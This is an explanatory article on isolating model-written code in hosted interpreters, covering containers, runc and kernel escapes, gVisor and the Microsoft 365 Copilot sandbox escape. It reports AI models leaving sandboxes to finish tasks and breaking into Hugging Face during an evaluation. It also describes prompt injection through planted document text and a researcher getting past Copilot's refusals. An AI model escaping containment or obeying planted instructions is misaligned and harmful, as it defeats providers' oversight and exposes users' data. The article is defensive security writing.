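# Isolating model-written code and documented attacks on hosted interpreters

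## What a hosted interpreter is and what has to be protected

A hosted interpreter is a service that runs code written by a language model on the provider's computers and returns the result. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce only text, so when they write a program, something else has to run it. OpenAI announced Code Interpreter for ChatGPT in *ChatGPT plugins* in 2023, offering it for solving mathematical problems, analysing data and converting files. Other companies have followed, including Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which added its own version in September 2025.

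The provider of a hosted interpreter runs programs that no person has read, often on machines that serve many customers at once, so it runs them in a sandbox. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a program can read, change and contact.

### One request from upload to answer

Suppose a user gives a chat assistant a spreadsheet of sales figures and asks which region did worst. The service copies the file into a sandbox. For developers who build on OpenAI's models, this happens automatically with any file in the model's input, according to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation. The model receives the question and a description of a Python tool, and writes a few lines of code to load the file and add up the columns. The provider's software passes the code to the sandbox, which runs it and sends back whatever it printed. The model reads this output as more text. If the code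 failed, the model can correct it and try again, and may repeat this several times before answering the user. It can also give the user files the code has made, such as a chart.

Providers publish little about how the model's code reaches the interpreter. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, the security company Trend Micro listed the programs running inside ChatGPT's sandbox and deduced that a small web application there probably receives the code and passes it to a Jupyter kernel, a program that executes Python piece by piece and remembers the results. (A Jupyter kernel is unrelated to an operating system's kernel.) Uploaded files and files that the model creates are in the same folder by default.

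The sandbox usually lasts for more than one question. A session is the period during which one sandbox keeps its files and running programs, so a follow-up request can use a table that the code has already loaded. OpenAI ends a developer's session after 20 minutes without use and discards everything in it. Each sandbox has 1 GB of memory unless the developer asks for more, up to 64 GB. According to Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter*, a session costs between $0.03 and $1.92, depending on memory. A provider can hardly reserve a physical machine for each customer at three cents, so many sandboxes have to share one. The host is the machine on which sandboxes run, and it can be physical or itself virtual.

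Hosted interpreters are also no longer limited to Python. The programmer Simon Willison tested ChatGPT's sandbox in January 2026 and found that it ran Bash, the standard command language of Linux, and ten other programming languages. It could also install additional software, and free accounts had the same features (Willison, 2026, *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*). The code still could not make direct requests to the internet, but the sandbox is now close to a general-purpose computer that anyone with an account can use.

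### Processes, the kernel and system calls

When the sandbox runs the sales script, the script becomes a process, a running program with its own share of memory. A process can do arithmetic in that memory by itself, but it needs the kernel to read a disk, use the network or start another program. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files, processes and devices.

A process does such things by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The line of Python that loads the spreadsheet leads to one system call that opens the file and others that read its contents. Each time, the processor switches from the script to the kernel, which checks whether the process may have what it requested and then returns the data or a refusal. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and the Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* page describes them as "the fundamental interface between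 an application and the Linux kernel". Programmers seldom notice them because library functions make the calls for them.

The kernel runs with full privileges. *A field guide to sandboxes for AI* (January 2026), by the engineer Luis Cardoso, describes any running program as a "kernel client". An operator can limit which requests the client may make, but a bug in how the kernel handles any permitted request may still give the client control of the machine. The *Security Model* of gVisor, a sandboxing program, uses the word exploit for code that takes advantage of such a bug to gain privileges, reach protected data or disrupt a service. It lists bugs reached through system calls as the most common kind. An escape occurs when code inside a sandbox gains access to the host or to another sandbox, whether through an exploit or in some other way.

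OpenAI calls its sandboxes "containers" and defines a container as a fully sandboxed virtual machine. In computing generally, the word means a more weakly isolated group of processes, which has its own view of the system but shares the host's kernel with everything else on the machine.

### The problem as OpenAI's researchers put it in 2021

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, was probably the first to state the problem clearly for model-written code. To measure how often Codex wrote correct programs, the researchers gave it 164 small programming problems and ran its answers against automatic tests. A 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on a single attempt. The researchers also drew 200 answers to each problem, which makes 32,800 programs for one full run, too many for people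 to read before running them.

Chen and colleagues gave two reasons for caution: programs from public sources have unknown intent, and generated programs are often incorrect. They wanted a sandbox that would stop a program from doing any of the following to a host or network:

- modifying it;
- gaining persistence on it, that is, leaving something behind that survives the end of the program;
- accessing its sensitive resources;
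- exfiltrating data from it, which means moving private data to someone who should not have it.

The experiment used gVisor to protect the host. gVisor is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program and sits between the code and the host's own kernel. Firewall rules protected neighbouring machines by blocking all connections except those needed to control the experiment.

The sandbox is now mainly of historical interest. It was used for a laboratory test with no customers or uploaded files, and OpenAI's current examples for Code Interpreter use GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model. Its goals still hold, and OpenAI kept them when it opened an interpreter to the public. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI named proper sandboxing as the primary consideration. It capped the resources of each session and blocked the code's internet access, accepting that this made the tool less useful. But a public service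 has more to protect than a laboratory test does, and bad code can get into it in more ways.

### Where dangerous code comes from

The most common source of harmful code is an honest mistake. The model misreads the request, or the user asks for something without understanding its effects, and the script deletes a file it should have kept or runs out of memory copying a large table. The code may look reasonable.

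A hostile user causes harm on purpose. Because the service runs code by design, an attacker needs only an account and a request, and the model writes the code. If the model refuses, the attacker can rephrase the request, so a provider has to assume that the sandbox will eventually run the most harmful program anyone can devise.

Danger can also come from text planted by a third party, even when the user means no harm. A language model receives the user's question, the contents of a file and the output of a program as one stretch of text, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from data. A cell in the sales spreadsheet might contain a sentence addressed to the model, and the model might act on it. Third-party text that a model treats as instructions is called prompt injection. The resulting code may be harmful or merely careless. In *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), a test of ten publicly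 downloadable models, insecure instructions planted in surrounding code raised the share of answers with significant security weaknesses from 2–5% to 77–92%.

Finally, the model itself may take a harmful step that nobody requested in the file or the chat. *How we contain Claude across products*, by Anthropic's engineers, argues that better models do not simply remove this risk, because they make fewer obvious errors but are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. It also reports that Claude models have left a sandbox to finish a task. In a more serious case, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test sandbox during an evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models, according to Midhat Fatimah's news report *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

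Anthropic sorts these dangers into three groups, one of which covers both careless and malicious users. Separating the two is useful for a hosted interpreter, because a control that reliably stops accidents may do very little against someone trying to get around it.

### What is at risk

The provider's first priority is protecting the host, because code that controls the host can reach the provider's own systems and any passwords or keys the host holds. The second is protecting other customers, whose sandboxes may be running on the same machine. Anthropic likewise describes the job of Claude's hosted code execution as protecting Anthropic's own infrastructure and keeping customers safe from one another.

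The user's own data, such as a spreadsheet, has to be inside the sandbox for the code to analyse it. An attacker can therefore misuse it without escaping the sandbox and needs only a way to send it out. An unrestricted network connection provides one, and could also let code in the sandbox attack a website or probe the provider's internal network. Cardoso lists several harms of this type that need no kernel flaw, including stolen access keys, leaked source code and large bills for wasted computing.

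Some pairings of source and target show how much the necessary protection varies.

| Source of the code | At risk | What goes wrong | Boundary that has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Host | A script uses up the memory or starts processes without end | Resource limits: caps on memory, processor time, disk, processes and duration |
| Honest mistake | User's own data | A script overwrites the spreadsheet | A working copy in the sandbox, with the original elsewhere |
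| Hostile user | Host | Code exploits a bug in the kernel | A further kernel between the code and the host's |
| Hostile user | Other customers | Code finds files from someone else's session | Separate storage, and a fresh sandbox for each session |
| Planted text | User's own data | Code sends the spreadsheet to a stranger | Control of egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox |
| Model itself | Outside systems | Code connects to a machine that nobody meant it to reach | Network rules enforced from outside the sandbox |

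Some of the remaining pairings need no new defense. Planted text that targets the host faces the same additional kernel as a hostile user. There is little need to stop a user who sets out to damage their own spreadsheet.

The table shows why no single product is enough. gVisor's developers leave resource exhaustion to limits that the host enforces, want network rules applied separately, and warn that an attacker doesn't need to escape the sandbox if a vulnerable service is reachable over the network. Cardoso similarly asks three questions of any sandbox: what the code shares with the host, what it can touch, and what survives between runs. A strong kernel boundary addresses only the first. Claude runs code in a gVisor sandbox, yet Anthropic's engineers spent most of their security work before launch on network configuration, how internal services identify one another, and the software that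 starts and manages the sandboxes.

### Why running code is not the flaw

On most computer systems, an outsider who can run code of their choosing has found one of the most serious kinds of flaw, which security researchers call remote code execution. Customers of a hosted interpreter pay to run their own code, so it is easy to misjudge how serious a discovery is.

OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, had to define what counted as running code outside the Python sandbox. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, quoted the rules as they stood that November. Running code inside the sandbox was out of scope because it was "an intended product feature", so merely listing the sandbox's files or processes was not a reportable flaw. Anyone who believed they had run code outside it had to include the system's own description of its kernel. The rules gave the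 description seen from inside the sandbox, with a kernel version dated 2016, so that researchers could check where their code had run before reporting.

The rule works well for the host, where there is a boundary to cross, but it doesn't cover a user's spreadsheet, which can leak without anyone crossing that boundary. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second programme, for safety problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. It accepts cases in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent, meaning a model that acts through tools, and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. Reports of access to data beyond a user's permissions still go to the older security programme. OpenAI named its browser, ChatGPT Agent and "similar agentic products" as examples, but did not say whether an ordinary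 chat that uses Code Interpreter is included.

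## Containers and the shared kernel

OpenAI's bounty rules could use the kernel's description to prove where code had run because ChatGPT's sandbox reports a different kernel from the host's. An ordinary Linux container shares the host's kernel, so code inside and outside it would report the same one, and the check would prove nothing. *Containers, Kubernetes & Workload Escape*, a textbook chapter on attacking cloud providers, accordingly calls a container "a set of instructions to the operating system" rather than a wall.

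### How Linux makes a container

Container software such as Docker starts an ordinary process and has the Linux kernel restrict it in several separate ways, since Linux has no single feature called a container.

Namespaces determine what a program in a container can see. A process namespace gives the program its own list of running processes, a mount namespace its own file tree, and a network namespace its own addresses and connections. A user namespace lets the program run as root (the account with full administrative powers) inside the container while the host treats it as an ordinary user. Docker leaves user namespaces off by default, so root in a Docker container is normally the host's root with some powers removed.

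Linux divides root's powers into about 40 capabilities, such as changing network settings or loading new code into the kernel, and Docker lets a container keep 14 of them by default. A program running as root in a container with these defaults can change who owns a file there, but it can't load new code into the kernel.

A seccomp filter lists the system calls that a process may make. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 of the more than 300 calls. A filter can check a system call and its numeric arguments, but not the memory those arguments point to. It can therefore block all file opening, but not the opening of a particular file by name.

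The container's files come in layers. The lower layers are read-only and hold a basic Linux system, Python and perhaps some data-analysis libraries. The container can write to a thin layer on top. OverlayFS, part of the kernel, presents the stack as one ordinary tree of files. When a program changes a file from a lower layer, the kernel copies it to the top layer and changes the copy. Many containers can share the same lower layers, and deleting the top layer removes everything the code changed. In 2025, the company Eye Security examined the interpreter of Microsoft's Copilot assistant and found an OverlayFS tree whose layers came from a folder on the host.

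Control groups, or cgroups, complete the set by capping memory and processor time.

### One file opened from Python

The script that loads the sales spreadsheet has to open it first. In a container, this happens as follows.

1. Python's file-opening function calls the standard C library, which makes the system call *openat*. From here on the host's own kernel code is running on the script's behalf.
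2. The kernel consults the seccomp filter, which lets the call through. Python could not even start without opening files.
3. The kernel looks up the file's path in the container's mount namespace. For a Python library, OverlayFS searches the writable layer and then the ones below. An uploaded file may be outside the layers altogether: Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, found that Copilot's upload folder was a folder on the host's disk, made visible inside the container.
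4. The kernel checks whether the script's user account may read the file, taking its capabilities into account.
5. The kernel returns a small number, and the script uses it in further system calls to read the contents.

A script in a container sends its requests directly to the host's kernel. The container's restrictions are checks that this kernel makes while it is already handling a request, so a bug in its path lookup, OverlayFS or disk software is a bug in the host.

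### The case against containers for untrusted code

The argument against relying on a container alone to isolate hostile code is that the code can send requests to the host's kernel and may also be able to influence the software that sets up containers. Both the kernel and that software have had exploitable flaws. Whoever controls the kernel controls every container on the machine, so one flaw can expose every customer whose code is running there.

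The trace above confirms that hostile code in a container can reach the shared kernel, since a program must make system calls to be useful. The flaws in runc show that whether such code can also reach the container software depends on what the provider lets customers do.

### Flaws in runc

runc is the small program that Docker and most Kubernetes systems use to create containers. (Kubernetes manages containers across many machines.) On 31 January 2024 its maintainers released version 1.1.12 to repair CVE-2024-21626, rated 8.6 out of 10 for severity. runc had left a reference to a folder on the host open while starting a container, and a malicious container could use it to reach the host's files. The security company Snyk, which found the flaw, published it under the name Leaky Vessels.

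In November 2025, Aleksa Sarai, an engineer at the Linux company SUSE, announced three more runc flaws in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (2025). All three involve special files that can be used to control the kernel. runc normally keeps containers from writing to these files, but a specially prepared container could trick runc into leaving them open or writing to the wrong one, and so take over or crash the host. Each flaw has a severity score of 7.3, but Sarai notes that the scores apply to runc itself and would probably be much higher for Docker or Kubernetes.

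The fix took more than 20 patches, released in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. One of the flaws existed because a 2019 fix was incomplete, according to Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025). The maintainers had known such an attack was possible and had discussed it at conferences, but the disclosure came before they had finished a more thorough fix. Sarai describes the mistakes as easy to make, and youki and crun, two other programs that do the same job, had similar ones.

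A user namespace that excluded the host's root user, or not running as root in the container, would have stopped attacks using two of the three bugs. AppArmor and SELinux, which add further access rules to Linux, could not stop the full version of the remaining attack. The LXC project, which develops another container system, didn't regard its similar bugs as security problems because its policy already treats containers without user namespaces as insecure.

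The 2025 flaws are good evidence that container software breaks, but weaker evidence that a chat user could have broken it. The attacks work only if the attacker can choose how a container starts. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), from the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, notes that controlling the recipe for building a container image is enough. A cloud platform that runs customers' own images is therefore exposed. A chat assistant usually starts every session from the provider's image, and the user supplies only code that runs later. Installing extra packages in ChatGPT's sandbox, as Willison did, doesn't change how that sandbox starts.

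### Flaws in the kernel

An attacker can exploit a kernel flaw without such control over start-up. In September 2026 the security company DepthFirst published a container escape through the part of Linux that handles Unix sockets, which programs on one machine use to talk to each other. A timing error made the kernel keep using memory it had already released. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reports that the flaw, CVE-2026-80521, had a severity score of 7.8 and gave code in a container root on the host. The default seccomp filters of Docker and Kubernetes allow the system calls involved, so an exploit did not have to bypass them.

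DepthFirst had a working exploit by 24 July, when it won a place in a Google competition for kernel exploits. It reported the bug on 5 August, and the kernel's maintainers published a fix the next day. But on 23 September, the day after DepthFirst's write-up, Ubuntu had still not shipped the fix for any of its three affected long-term releases, although exploit code was already public. Operators could apply the maintainers' patch directly, and there were no confirmed attacks.

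It was at least the fourth kernel escape of the year. One in April was in the kernel's cryptographic code. GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499), found by the company Nebula Security, came in July. Krčmář wrote in *Chyba GhostLock umožňuje uniknout z kontejneru a získat roota* that any logged-in user could exploit it. SCTPhantom (CVE-2026-64564), rated 8.5, followed in August. Antipov (2026) reported in *18 лет в ядре Linux* that it had been in Linux for 18 years.

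DepthFirst concludes that organisations should stop treating containers as a security boundary, because AI has made escapes much easier to find. DepthFirst is a security company promoting its own bug-finding model, so it benefits from this conclusion. But a researcher at OpenAI had independently reported the same bug, and the April and July discoveries also involved AI. Anyone relying on a shared kernel now has to patch much faster than Ubuntu did in this case.

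### The escape from Microsoft 365 Copilot

Ori Lahav of Rubrik Zero Labs, a data security company's research group, presented the best-documented escape from a hosted interpreter in August 2026. It used neither a kernel bug nor a runc bug. The interpreter belonged to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's email and documents and runs model-written Python to analyse files or make charts. Copilot refused to run code that examined its surroundings, but Lahav found a reliable way past the refusals.

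Lahav then discovered that the sandbox was built on Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, a product that anyone can rent from Microsoft. After that, the research could continue in a rented copy, without a chat assistant. Several boundaries separated the code from anything valuable, and only some of them failed.

| Boundary | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary user and root, inside the sandbox | Failed. The ordinary user could edit a start-up script that ran as root |
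| Sandbox and internet | Held. Connections and address lookups were both blocked |
| Sandbox and other Copilot sessions | Held |
| Sandbox and host | Failed, through a service running on the host |
| Host and internet | Open. The host needed outside access for its normal work |
| Host and other customers | Held. No other customer's containers were on that host |

The service on the host was part of the software that fetches container images. It ran as root, accepted requests without authenticating the sender, and did not properly check the names in them. Code in the sandbox could reach it at a local network address and use it to write files on the host. Lahav used this to run any program there as root.

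Microsoft's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) adds that the attacker's container had to be configured to use the host's network, which meant it had no network namespace of its own. The failure was therefore partly due to configuration, because the container lacked a standard restriction that would have kept it from reaching a poorly secured service. A stricter seccomp filter would probably not have helped, because contacting a local address takes only ordinary network calls, which the Jupyter software that runs the model's Python also needs.

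With root on the host, Lahav could copy documents that the user uploaded during the session and send them out over the host's internet connection. This alone exposed little, since very little of a company's data ever enters the sandbox. But an attacker could also use the connection to send text back through the sandbox. Copilot, already manipulated by a prompt injection, would treat that text as instructions and carry them out with the victim's access to mail, files, calendar and chats. The whole attack could start with the victim uploading a Word document that contained hidden text.

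Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Lahav recorded the demonstration, so the connection to the attacker in the video is simulated. Lahav says the rest is real. Microsoft confirmed the vulnerability and paid a $48,000 bounty.

Lahav reported the problems on 10 February 2026. Microsoft fixed the route to root inside the sandbox on 19 March and the escape to the host in mid-April. It published an advisory on 9 June, with a severity of 8.8 and no known exploitation. The advisory doesn't mention Copilot, so someone searching for Copilot flaws would easily miss it. Microsoft filed it under Azure Kubernetes Service, a product for running containers, and told customers to update the system image on their machines to version v0.20260213.5. That filing makes some sense, because the faulty service also ran on the hosts of ordinary Azure customers, where a web application that could be tricked into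 sending requests might have given an attacker the same access.

### A hardened container for a single customer

A provider could answer that all this concerns badly configured containers on shared machines, not a container that permits very few system calls on a host running only one customer's code.

Restricting system calls does reduce risk, but some are hard to block. SCTPhantom was in the code for SCTP, a network protocol that a script adding up sales figures never uses, so a strict filter could block the protocol. GhostLock was in the kernel's handling of futexes, which programs use to make one thread wait for another, and a filter that refused them all would break a great deal of ordinary software. Unix sockets are also hard to block, because Python's standard event loop, on which Jupyter relies, opens a pair of them when it starts. Providers are also moving toward interpreters that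 need more system calls. An interpreter that offers Bash, ten more languages and installable packages needs a wide range of them, and its operator can't know in advance which ones.

Giving each customer a separate host is the stronger half of the reply. In 2021 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used an old runc flaw to escape from a container in Azure and became root on the underlying machine. That machine was a virtual machine reserved for the researchers, so the escape by itself exposed no other customers. They later found a separate route to other customers through the system that managed the cluster. In the Copilot case, Lahav was also alone on the host and could not reach anyone else's containers. Whether one flaw exposes every tenant therefore depends on how the provider places them, but in both cases the other customers were protected by the virtual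 machine rather than the container.

A separate host also doesn't protect a customer whose own session is under attack. Lahav's victim didn't share a machine with anyone and could still have lost email and files, because the host had an internet connection that the sandbox lacked. A hardened container on a dedicated machine is probably enough for customers running their own code. It may not be enough for a hosted interpreter, because any uploaded document could influence the code the model writes.

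DepthFirst recommends moving untrusted code into microVMs, which give each workload its own kernel. In a post on hosting the AI agent OpenClaw, Microsoft describes the same change, from containers that share a kernel to containers inside microVMs, so that an attacker who escapes the container must still escape a virtual machine. Virtual machine isolation can also fail. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported in October that a Linux flaw had let a virtual machine read its host's memory in the hosting company Vercel's live sandboxes, although researchers ran code on the host only in laboratory tests.

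## gVisor, a kernel that runs as an ordinary program

Like a microVM, gVisor puts a second kernel between untrusted code and the host, but without a virtual machine. Google released it as open source in 2018. To use it with Docker or Kubernetes, operators install a program called runsc in place of the usual runc and keep their container images unchanged. System calls from the container then go to gVisor instead of the host's kernel.

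### The Sentry, the Gofer and the platform

The main part of gVisor is the Sentry, an application kernel, which is a program that answers system calls in place of the host's kernel. Each sandbox has its own Sentry, which runs on the host as an ordinary process with very few privileges. Google's engineers wrote its versions of Linux's memory management, file systems and networking from scratch in Go, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in kernels written in C.

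In gVisor's original design the Sentry could not open files on the host, so a separate process, the Gofer, opened them for it. The Gofer has slightly more privileges than the Sentry but no access to the host's network, according to gVisor's blog (2019). Since 2023 gVisor has defaulted to a setting called directfs, which lets the Sentry open the container's files itself.

A gVisor platform intercepts system calls and passes them to the Sentry. gVisor currently supports two platforms. Systrap, the default, uses seccomp to make the host's kernel stop any thread that makes a system call and send it a signal, which hands control to gVisor. The KVM platform uses the processor's virtualization hardware instead. gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM for physical machines and notes that Systrap is often faster inside a virtual machine.

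The Sentry handles many system calls entirely by itself. gVisor's *Introduction to gVisor security* gives the example of a program requesting its process number. The Sentry finds the number in its table of the sandbox's processes and returns it without making any system call of its own.

### The same file, opened through gVisor

Opening the sales spreadsheet begins as it does in a container, but the request then takes a different path.

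1. The script makes the system call *openat*, and the platform intercepts it. With Systrap, the host's kernel stops the script's thread but does not act on the request.
2. The Sentry looks up the path in the sandbox's file tree and checks whether the script's user account may read the file. All of this is the Sentry's own code.
3. If the file exists only in the Sentry's memory, as some temporary files do, the Sentry opens it alone. For a spreadsheet stored on the host, it makes its own call to the host's kernel, which returns a file descriptor, the small number that stands for an open file. If the operator has turned directfs off, the Sentry instead sends a request to the Gofer over a local connection, and the Gofer opens the file and passes back the descriptor.
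4. The Sentry gives the script a different file descriptor, which is valid only inside the sandbox.
5. When the script reads the contents, the Sentry makes its own read call to the host and passes on the data.

The host's kernel still reads the disk, but the script does not choose the exact arguments of the system calls the kernel receives. Attacks on kernel bugs often depend on carefully chosen arguments. According to gVisor's security model, turning directfs off also prevents the Sentry from making the host's file-opening calls.

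### How much of Linux the Sentry provides

In 2019 gVisor's developers counted about 350 system calls in Linux, of which the Sentry handled 237. It did this using only 53 of the host's system calls, or 68 with networking, and the host's kernel killed the sandbox if the Sentry made any other call. Coverage has since grown, and one version of gVisor's table for Intel and AMD processors lists full or partial support for 274 of 350 calls, while the table for ARM processors lists 250 of 294. The missing calls include those that load new code into the kernel.

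The number of calls is a rough measure, because some lead to much more kernel code than others. Which calls are missing from the Sentry's short list matters more. For example, the Sentry can't create sockets on the host by default. It handles networking in its own code and exchanges finished packets with a virtual network device. The pair of Unix sockets that Python's event loop opens should likewise exist only inside the Sentry. Code in a gVisor sandbox therefore should not have been able to reach the Unix socket flaw that DepthFirst published in September 2026 as directly as code in a container could.

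In 2020 a bug in the Linux kernel's handling of network packets allowed escapes from containers, and Docker's default settings gave containers the capability an attacker needed. The attack did not work against gVisor because the Sentry supports the same kind of socket but not the option that contained the bug, according to gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020). Google likewise told customers in Google Cloud's *gVisor* that workloads in GKE Sandbox, its optional gVisor setting for Kubernetes, were not affected.

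### Seccomp filters and virtual machines

A seccomp filter on an ordinary container leaves the host's kernel to carry out every system call it permits. gVisor also uses seccomp, but it passes none of the code's calls through to the host. It uses one filter to redirect them to the Sentry and a second to restrict the Sentry itself. The second filter can be strict because the Sentry needs roughly the same few calls whatever the code inside does.

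A virtual machine resembles gVisor more closely, since both have an inner kernel that serves only the sandboxed code. In a virtual machine, that kernel is usually a complete copy of Linux, which runs behind the processor's virtualization hardware and uses emulated disks and network cards. gVisor has no emulated devices. It also takes memory from the host and returns it as needed, whereas an operator normally has to set memory aside for each virtual machine in advance.

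gVisor's own developers differ in emphasis on how the two compare in safety. Their security introduction calls virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation". Perot and Chen (2026), in *gVisor is being donated to CNCF*, describe gVisor's security as "empirically-equivalent" to theirs, and complain that auditors and regulators often take virtualization as a proxy for security. They base the comparison on gVisor's track record. That is useful evidence, but a product's record also depends on how many people have tried to break it, and Perot and Chen are hardly neutral.

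### What gVisor costs

gVisor slows some work a great deal and other work hardly at all. Arithmetic runs directly on the processor, so adding up columns that are already in memory should take no longer than in a container. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no added cost for pure computation and very little for training a small neural network.

gVisor's overhead comes from work that needs a kernel. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a peer-reviewed workshop paper from the University of Wisconsin, measured this overhead by running gVisor and runc on the same server.

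| Work | gVisor compared with an ordinary container, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Simple system call that the Sentry answers alone | 2.2 times slower |
| Opening and closing a file in the Sentry's memory | 12 times slower |
| Opening and closing a file on the host, through the Gofer | 216 times slower |
| Reading small files | 11 times slower |
| Importing Python libraries stored on the host | Usually 2 to 4 times slower |
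| Downloading 1 MB | About the same |
| Downloading 1 GB | 2.8 times slower |
| Starting and removing one container | About 10% slower |

The Gofer caused the worst result. Opening and closing a file through it took about half a millisecond, compared with 2.4 microseconds in a container. A user loading one spreadsheet would not notice the delay, but a large software installation could easily involve ten thousand files, which would add about five seconds.

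Young and colleagues also found that placing Python libraries in the Sentry's own memory made imports 40% to 70% faster than through the Gofer, and sometimes faster than in an ordinary container. This suits a hosted interpreter, because the provider knows in advance which libraries most sessions will need.

These results are now mostly out of date. Young and colleagues tested the KVM platform and an older one, ptrace, which used a Linux debugging feature and was very slow. Systrap has since become the default, and with directfs on, the Sentry no longer needs the Gofer to open each file. The *Performance Guide* is also out of date. It recommends Systrap, but most of its measurements use ptrace.

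Later work still finds overhead in system calls and memory. In a 2021 post on gVisor's blog, engineers at the Chinese company Ant concluded that they could reduce the overhead of intercepting system calls but never remove it. Its effect depends on how often a program makes system calls, and most of Ant's programs made fewer than 200,000 a second. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) found gVisor slower than Edera, a competing product, on every system call it tested. Edera was 41.8% slower than Docker at creating a new process, so gVisor was further behind. The paper was written to present Edera, so its results call for caution, though this finding agrees with the 2019 results.

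Memory is slower because gVisor translates addresses twice, from the program to the Sentry and from the Sentry to the host. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one memory-heavy program for 80 minutes and added a competing one every ten minutes, up to seven. gVisor started out slower than runc and lost more speed as competing programs were added, because all the sandboxes were competing for the same lock in the host's kernel. Customers can therefore still slow one another down through the host's kernel, even though each sandbox has a kernel of its own.

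### Who runs model-written code on it

Google has built gVisor into App Engine, Cloud Run and Cloud Functions, which run customers' programs without the customer managing a server. The hosting company DigitalOcean also uses gVisor for customers' code on its App Platform, according to gVisor's *Applications*. These services accept programs from anyone, whether a person or a model wrote them, so they face much the same risk from hostile code as a hosted interpreter.

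The Chinese technology company Tencent gives the most detailed account of running model-written code in gVisor. On gVisor's blog in April 2026, Tencent engineers Yifeng Tan, Hua Liu and Hui Chen reported running millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train coding agents. During training, a model repeatedly tries to repair real software and learns from whether its changes pass the tests. Tencent chose gVisor partly because it runs inside ordinary cloud virtual machines, while microVMs, in Tencent's view, need physical servers, which cost more.

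The Tencent engineers also tested whether gVisor behaves like Linux, which matters for an interpreter that may run any software a user installs. They ran 74,379 coding tasks in both gVisor and ordinary containers. At first, 85.18% passed in gVisor and 86.78% in containers. After the engineers fixed the differences they found, gVisor's pass rate rose to 86.91%. Many failures came from a few projects, so one repair could fix hundreds of tasks. Some differences would have been hard to spot from test results alone. For example, a small error in how gVisor handled one system call made tmux, a program for managing command-line sessions, use 96.6% of a processor core while doing nothing useful.

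Anthropic's engineers have confirmed that Claude's hosted code execution uses gVisor. OpenAI's use is less well documented. Its researchers described the gVisor sandbox for Codex in 2021. *What Google giving away gVisor means for AI sandboxes* (Owen, 2026) quotes a November 2026 headline from the technology publication The New Stack that called gVisor "a code sandbox used by Anthropic and OpenAI".

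Google is handing gVisor to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which accepted it on 28 September 2026. Perot and Chen write that developers outside Google will gain the right to approve changes, and that later voting rules will prevent Google from deciding alone. This reduces the risk that Google controls a central part of the security of competitors that rely on gVisor.

### The old kernel version inside ChatGPT

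OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules gave a kernel description dated 2016 for code running in ChatGPT's Python sandbox, probably because the sandbox used gVisor rather than a dangerously old version of Linux. In Debian's copy of gVisor's source file *linux64.go*, the reply to any program that requests the kernel version is fixed as Linux 4.4.0, built on 10 January 2016. A fully updated gVisor sandbox can therefore appear to run a ten-year-old kernel.

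The match is good evidence that gVisor handled the system calls of ChatGPT's Python sandbox when OpenAI wrote the rules. It doesn't show how old that copy of gVisor was, what the host's real kernel was, how OpenAI configured the sandbox, or whether every OpenAI product that runs code uses the same one. OpenAI describes its containers as virtual machines, which is consistent with the match because gVisor can run inside a virtual machine.

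### After a flaw in the Sentry

If code in a sandbox exploits a bug in the Sentry and takes control of it, the attacker controls a process that can make only a few dozen system calls. With gVisor's default settings, this process can't create new network connections or start another program on the host. It can open files, because directfs is on by default, but only those the operator has given the sandbox. To escape, the attacker needs a second flaw, either in the part of the host's kernel that those few calls can reach or in a neighbouring component such as the Gofer. The Sentry and Linux share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to work against both.

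For this reason, the developers don't count control of the Sentry as an escape. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* policy requires anyone reporting an escape to show an effect on the host beyond both layers.

The second step is harder than the first, but it may be possible. The Sentry sometimes uses the host's futex call, and GhostLock, one of the container escapes of 2026, was a flaw in how the kernel handles futexes. The Sentry's filter may well have blocked that attack, but an operator who is slow to update the host's kernel weakens the layer that gVisor depends on once the Sentry is compromised.

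### Published flaws

stack.watch's *Google Gvisor*, a page that collects vulnerability records, lists nine for gVisor: three from 2018, none from 2019 to 2023, and six since. The low number partly reflects the developers' policy. They generally give a flaw a CVE number, the standard identifier for a published vulnerability, only if it crosses the sandbox's boundary and the attacker doesn't control how the sandbox is set up. Bugs that stay inside one sandbox usually don't receive one.

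The flaw most relevant to a hosted interpreter is CVE-2026-95702, published on 9 October 2026 with a severity of 8.5. It let code with a container's standard privileges take control of the Sentry. The bug was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. In 2019 gVisor's developers listed use-after-free among the errors that Go eliminates. Go does prevent it in ordinary code, but the Sentry also keeps its own records of the memory behind the sandbox's files, and a mistake in those records can reintroduce it. The host's restrictions on the Sentry still applied, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to escape. gVisor's 31 August release contained the fix, so operators had more than five weeks to install it before the CVE was published.

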